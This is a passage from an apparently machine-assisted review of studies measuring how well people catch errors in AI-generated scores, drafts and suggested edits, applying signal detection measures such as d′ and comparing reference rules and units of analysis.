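After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. These ratings are weak evidence of how well they had checked the drafts, because a physician who overlooks an error has no reason to lower either rating.

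### Experts checking an AI's scores

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report both rates in *EduPanel*, although their experts checked scores, not text. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Each unit is one video's score on one criterion, so 12 videos and ten criteria gave 120 units.

Twelve people with teaching experience first scored the videos without the AI. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each one on a five-point scale, and could change their own scores. They read in the instructions that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some of its scores.

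The researchers altered 34 scores by at least two points each and later dropped eight that didn't make valid tests, which left 26 planted errors. For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores within one point of the reference score.

If agreement of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. Dong and colleagues don't calculate d′, but these rates give:

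d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.151 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.13

c = −(−0.151 − 1.282) / 2 ≈ 0.72

The experts could therefore tell wrong scores from right ones to some extent, and tended to accept scores. A d′ of 1.13 predicts an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, close to the 0.77 that Dong and colleagues calculated from the full five-point scale.

The result depends heavily on the size of the planted errors. The experts flagged 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Assuming the same false-alarm rate for all three sizes, d′ would be 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. A researcher who planted only four-point errors would have reported much better detection by the experts.

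These rates also don't measure how well the experts caught the AI's own mistakes. The researchers left out of the comparison six unaltered scores that were more than a point away from the reference, and the 80 "correct" scores include some that were one point off. Across all 120 units, 47% of the AI's original scores differed from the reference, usually by one point. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may therefore have been justified.

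### Five reference rules

A single researcher set the main reference scores after reading the experts' unaided scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. To check how much this affected the results, Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with four sets of reference scores calculated from the unaided scores alone.

| Reference score | Experts' average error before seeing the AI's scores | Average error afterwards | Area under the ROC curve |
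|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's decision | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mean, rounded | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Most common score | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest scores | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The area under the curve hardly changes, probably because the planted errors were large and the researchers excluded cases where the experts' consensus was unclear. The improvement in the experts' own scores is less stable, ranging from 0.05 to 0.14 points.

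The researcher's reference is biased towards the later scores, because the AI's comments could have influenced both. The other four references are biased towards the earlier scores, because they are averages or summaries of those scores. The true improvement may lie between the two estimates, and part of it could come from practice, since no group scored the videos twice without the AI.

A consensus can also be wrong. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI identified the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If the consensus were the reference, an expert who rejected the AI's criticism of that video could get credit for catching an AI error.

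### Why revised scores don't measure repair

The experts changed their own score in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. The 21% is not a repair rate, because the experts were not editing the AI's scores. If an expert has given a video 4 for pacing and the AI's planted score is 1, the expert should keep the 4. Treating an unchanged score as a failure to repair would count this correct response as a miss.

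On the planted errors, 17% of the experts' revisions made the score worse, moving it towards the AI's false score and away from the reference. Dong and colleagues report this alongside a 16% rate of "constructive adoption" for correct AI scores, but the 17% is a share of revisions, while the 16% is a share of all the experts' scores. As shares of all scores, the rates are about 4% and 16%, so the experts followed the AI much more often when it was right.

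These revision figures should be read with some caution. The revisions on correct items all fell on 19% of the 80 items, or about 15. They made up 17% of all scores, so about nine in ten experts must have revised their score on each of those 15 items. Experts deciding independently would rarely agree so closely on which scores to change.

### Reviewers with prompts for reflection

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a short exercise helps people notice what is wrong with an AI draft. Each of the 214 participants read the AI's plan for a writing task and the draft that followed from it, then rated how ready they were. The next step depended on the group:

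| Group | People | Exercise before the final review |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | None |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identify an assumption behind a step of the plan |
| What if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Both exercises |

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback on them. The researchers compared the feedback with the errors they had planted in three of the five tasks. The plan for analyzing product reviews had one wrong step, the plan for rewriting meeting minutes lacked a step, and the plan for a news summary had irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so each error carried over.

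Participants who accepted a faulty plan or draft counted as overreliant, and those who rejected a sound one counted as underreliant. If the whole draft is the unit, the rates of overreliance and underreliance are the miss rate and false-alarm rate for detecting faults. Neither rate measures how well people repair a draft, because participants didn't edit anything.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant, with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19, which for groups of these sizes means a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. No other pair differed significantly, including the assumptions group and the group with no prompt. The evidence that the assumptions exercise worked better than the what-if exercise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked better than no prompt, though Ghosh and colleagues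 call it the most effective at reducing overreliance.

The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of underreliance, although those differences weren't significant. If both results hold in a larger experiment, they would suggest better sensitivity, because an exercise that only made people more suspicious would lower overreliance and raise underreliance.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a regression to allow for differences between people and tasks. The adjusted accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group given both exercises, 52% for the group given no prompt and 58% for the what-if group. In the raw data, by contrast, the assumptions group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

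A likely cause is that the regression coded wrong judgements as 1 and right ones as 0. Subtracting the adjusted percentages from 100 gives 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, which restores the raw order of all four groups. The same mistake would explain why the regression makes tasks with planted errors look easier than sound ones, even though raw accuracy was lower on the tasks with errors. The adjusted percentages are best left out of any comparison until someone checks the data.

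Participants rated the combination of the two exercises as the most helpful, but the group that did both was not significantly more accurate than any other group.

### Writers accepting or dismissing suggestions

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built and tested InkSync, a text editor in which an AI suggests edits and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. Each suggested edit is one unit. The editor can warn the writer that a suggestion adds new information and offer web searches for checking it.

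Thirty-five people adapted a travel agency's emails to particular customers and destinations. The researchers chose Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia as the destinations because the participants probably wouldn't know them well. The AI alternated between its normal instructions and instructions to add subtle factual errors.

| | Without warnings | With warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate suggestions per session | 2.5 | 3.1 |
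| Inaccurate suggestions per session | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate suggestions accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Inaccurate suggestions kept out of the email | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The help clearly made a difference, but less than the paper's introduction implies. The introduction describes the checking procedure as reducing the number of inaccurate edits accepted by 44%, but that figure is the share of inaccurate edits that people kept out when they had help. The number they accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or about 26%. Practice may account for some of that drop if everyone did the task without warnings first, as the numbering of the tasks suggests.

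The results don't show how many accurate suggestions people dismissed, so the improvement could come from a change in criterion alone. For example, if people dismissed 5% of the accurate suggestions without warnings and 14% with them, d′ would be 0.92 in both cases. The warnings would then have made people more suspicious of new information but no better at telling true from false.

Dismissing an accurate suggestion also isn't quite the same as a false alarm in an edited draft, because an email may still be good without recommending a particular beach.

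In another task, participants audited emails that other people had edited, marking the AI's contributions as verified or incorrect. Editing with warnings and then auditing prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate suggestions. If the audited emails were typical, the auditors caught about half of those that the editors had left in. The auditors only marked errors, so the 73% includes some that were detected but not corrected.

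An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why the number of units matters when comparing finished texts. Major factual errors appeared in 14.8% of emails written with an AI chat or comment tool, and in 6% of emails edited by hand or with AI help for grammar and tone alone. But the first group averaged four or five personalised recommendations per email, and the second averaged between one and three, so the rate of major errors per recommendation may have been about the same.

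### Notes, messages and code without a reference

Two 2026 studies, by Guo and colleagues and by Jeong and colleagues, compare AI-drafted clinical notes with the signed versions. They describe thousands of edits in detail, including what clinicians added, removed and softened, but they don't include independent judgements of whether each statement was right before and after the edit.

Without those judgements, nobody can count any of the four outcomes. A useful next step would be to have two clinicians judge a few hundred statements from the drafts against recordings of the visits.

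Research on patient messages often has the same limitation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Researchers commonly used edit distance and message length to describe how clinicians used the drafts. In trials in real clinics, clinicians adopted few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

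Results are more encouraging for an older kind of draft, clinical notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, human review removed all such errors from at least 88% of the affected notes.

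That is far better than in Biro and colleagues' study, where physicians corrected one third of the erroneous replies. But speech recognition tends to produce words that sound like the right ones and make no sense in context, so a reader can often spot the error from the sentence alone, while a reply that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug reads perfectly well. The two results also count different things, because the drop in the share of faulty notes reflects any errors the reviewers added as well as those they corrected.

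No 2026 study of people editing AI-written programs seems to give all four counts. Researchers could get them by judging each instruction in the AI's code before anyone edits it, then running the same tests on every programmer's version.

### Missing content

*For the record* also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to find in drafted notes, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. This is plausible, and language models that review answer keys are much worse at finding omissions than other errors, but there is less evidence from people.

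In Biro and colleagues' simulation, five of the 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, which Medical Economics describes as an omission. No more than seven caught any one of the other errors, and a difference of two physicians could easily be due to chance. The ketoacidosis draft also gave generic advice about stomach viruses as well as failing to warn the parents of an emergency. A unit-level score would count these as a wrong claim and an omission, and a physician might fix only one.

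Ghosh and colleagues included one task with a missing step, but they make no claim about which type of error is harder to notice because the tasks also differed in length, subject and difficulty.

A better test would give half the editors a discharge letter with the wrong dose of a medicine and the other half the same letter with the dose left out. Each editor could see several letters, with the two versions assigned at random. Any difference in how often people supplied the right dose would then come from the type of error rather than its subject.

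### Differences between people and between scoring rules

The results look comparable until the tasks and units stand beside them.

| Study | What people did | Unit | Share of units wrong | Errors caught | Right units rejected or spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Edited replies | Draft | 22% | 33% | Not in either summary |
| Dong and colleagues | Rated agreement with scores | Score on one criterion | 25% | 44% | 10% |
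| Ghosh and colleagues | Wrote feedback | Draft | 60% | Most in the assumptions group | Fewest in the assumptions group |
| Laban and colleagues | Accepted or dismissed edits | Suggested edit | 50–55% | 23%, or 44% with warnings | Not given |

The figure was 44% for both Dong and colleagues' experts and InkSync's users with warnings, but their tasks differed, so the match doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. The experts only had to express disagreement, while InkSync's users had to decide whether a suggestion would go into the email. The physicians had the hardest task, because they had to find the error in running text and write a correct replacement. Some physicians who missed the error may have been uneasy about the draft without knowing what to change.

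The choice of unit can make an even larger difference. Suppose one of Dong and colleagues' experts independently flags 44% of wrong scores and 10% of right ones, and every video has ten scores with at most one error. If each video's set of scores is treated as one unit, and any flag counts as rejecting the set, the same expert would reject 78% of the sets with an error and 65% of those without one, and d′ would fall from 1.13 to 0.39.

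Ghosh and colleagues use a stricter rule for hits, which requires a reviewer to recognise the planted error, but a complaint about anything in a sound draft can still count as a false alarm. Under that rule, the expert's hit rate would be 44% and the false-alarm rate 65%, for a d′ of −0.54. The expert would seem to do worse than someone guessing, although the expert's judgement had not changed. Longer drafts make this problem worse because reviewers have more places to find imaginary faults.

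Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. InkSync's users saw the same kind of suggestions and were scored by the same rule with and without warnings, so the change from 23% to 44% reflects how they behaved. The same is true of the difference between Ghosh and colleagues' assumptions and what-if groups. Dong and colleagues' figures for small and large errors also come from the same people, but the difference between those figures is due to the errors.

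Biro and colleagues gave each of their 20 physicians four faulty drafts, which is too few to tell differences in skill from luck. One physician caught all four errors. But if every physician had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, at least one of the 20 would catch all four in about 22% of such experiments. On average, about four would catch none.

The proportion of errors probably affects people's behaviour as well. About half of the suggestions shown to InkSync's users contained an error, and the users rated the AI's accuracy 3.2 out of 5 on average. Fewer than a quarter of the drafts shown to the physicians contained one, and nearly all of the physicians trusted the AI. People who expect few errors have good reason to change less, so part of the difference in hit rates may come from the mix of drafts the researchers chose.

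Results also depend on how much participants know, which researchers can control. Laban and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar destinations, so the 23% partly reflects how little the participants knew about Madagascar. The five translation students who repaired 87% of the wrong words had the English text in front of them and instructions to correct errors. The physicians had to recognise a medical emergency from a short message while most of the other drafts were fine, so the students weren't necessarily more careful than they were.
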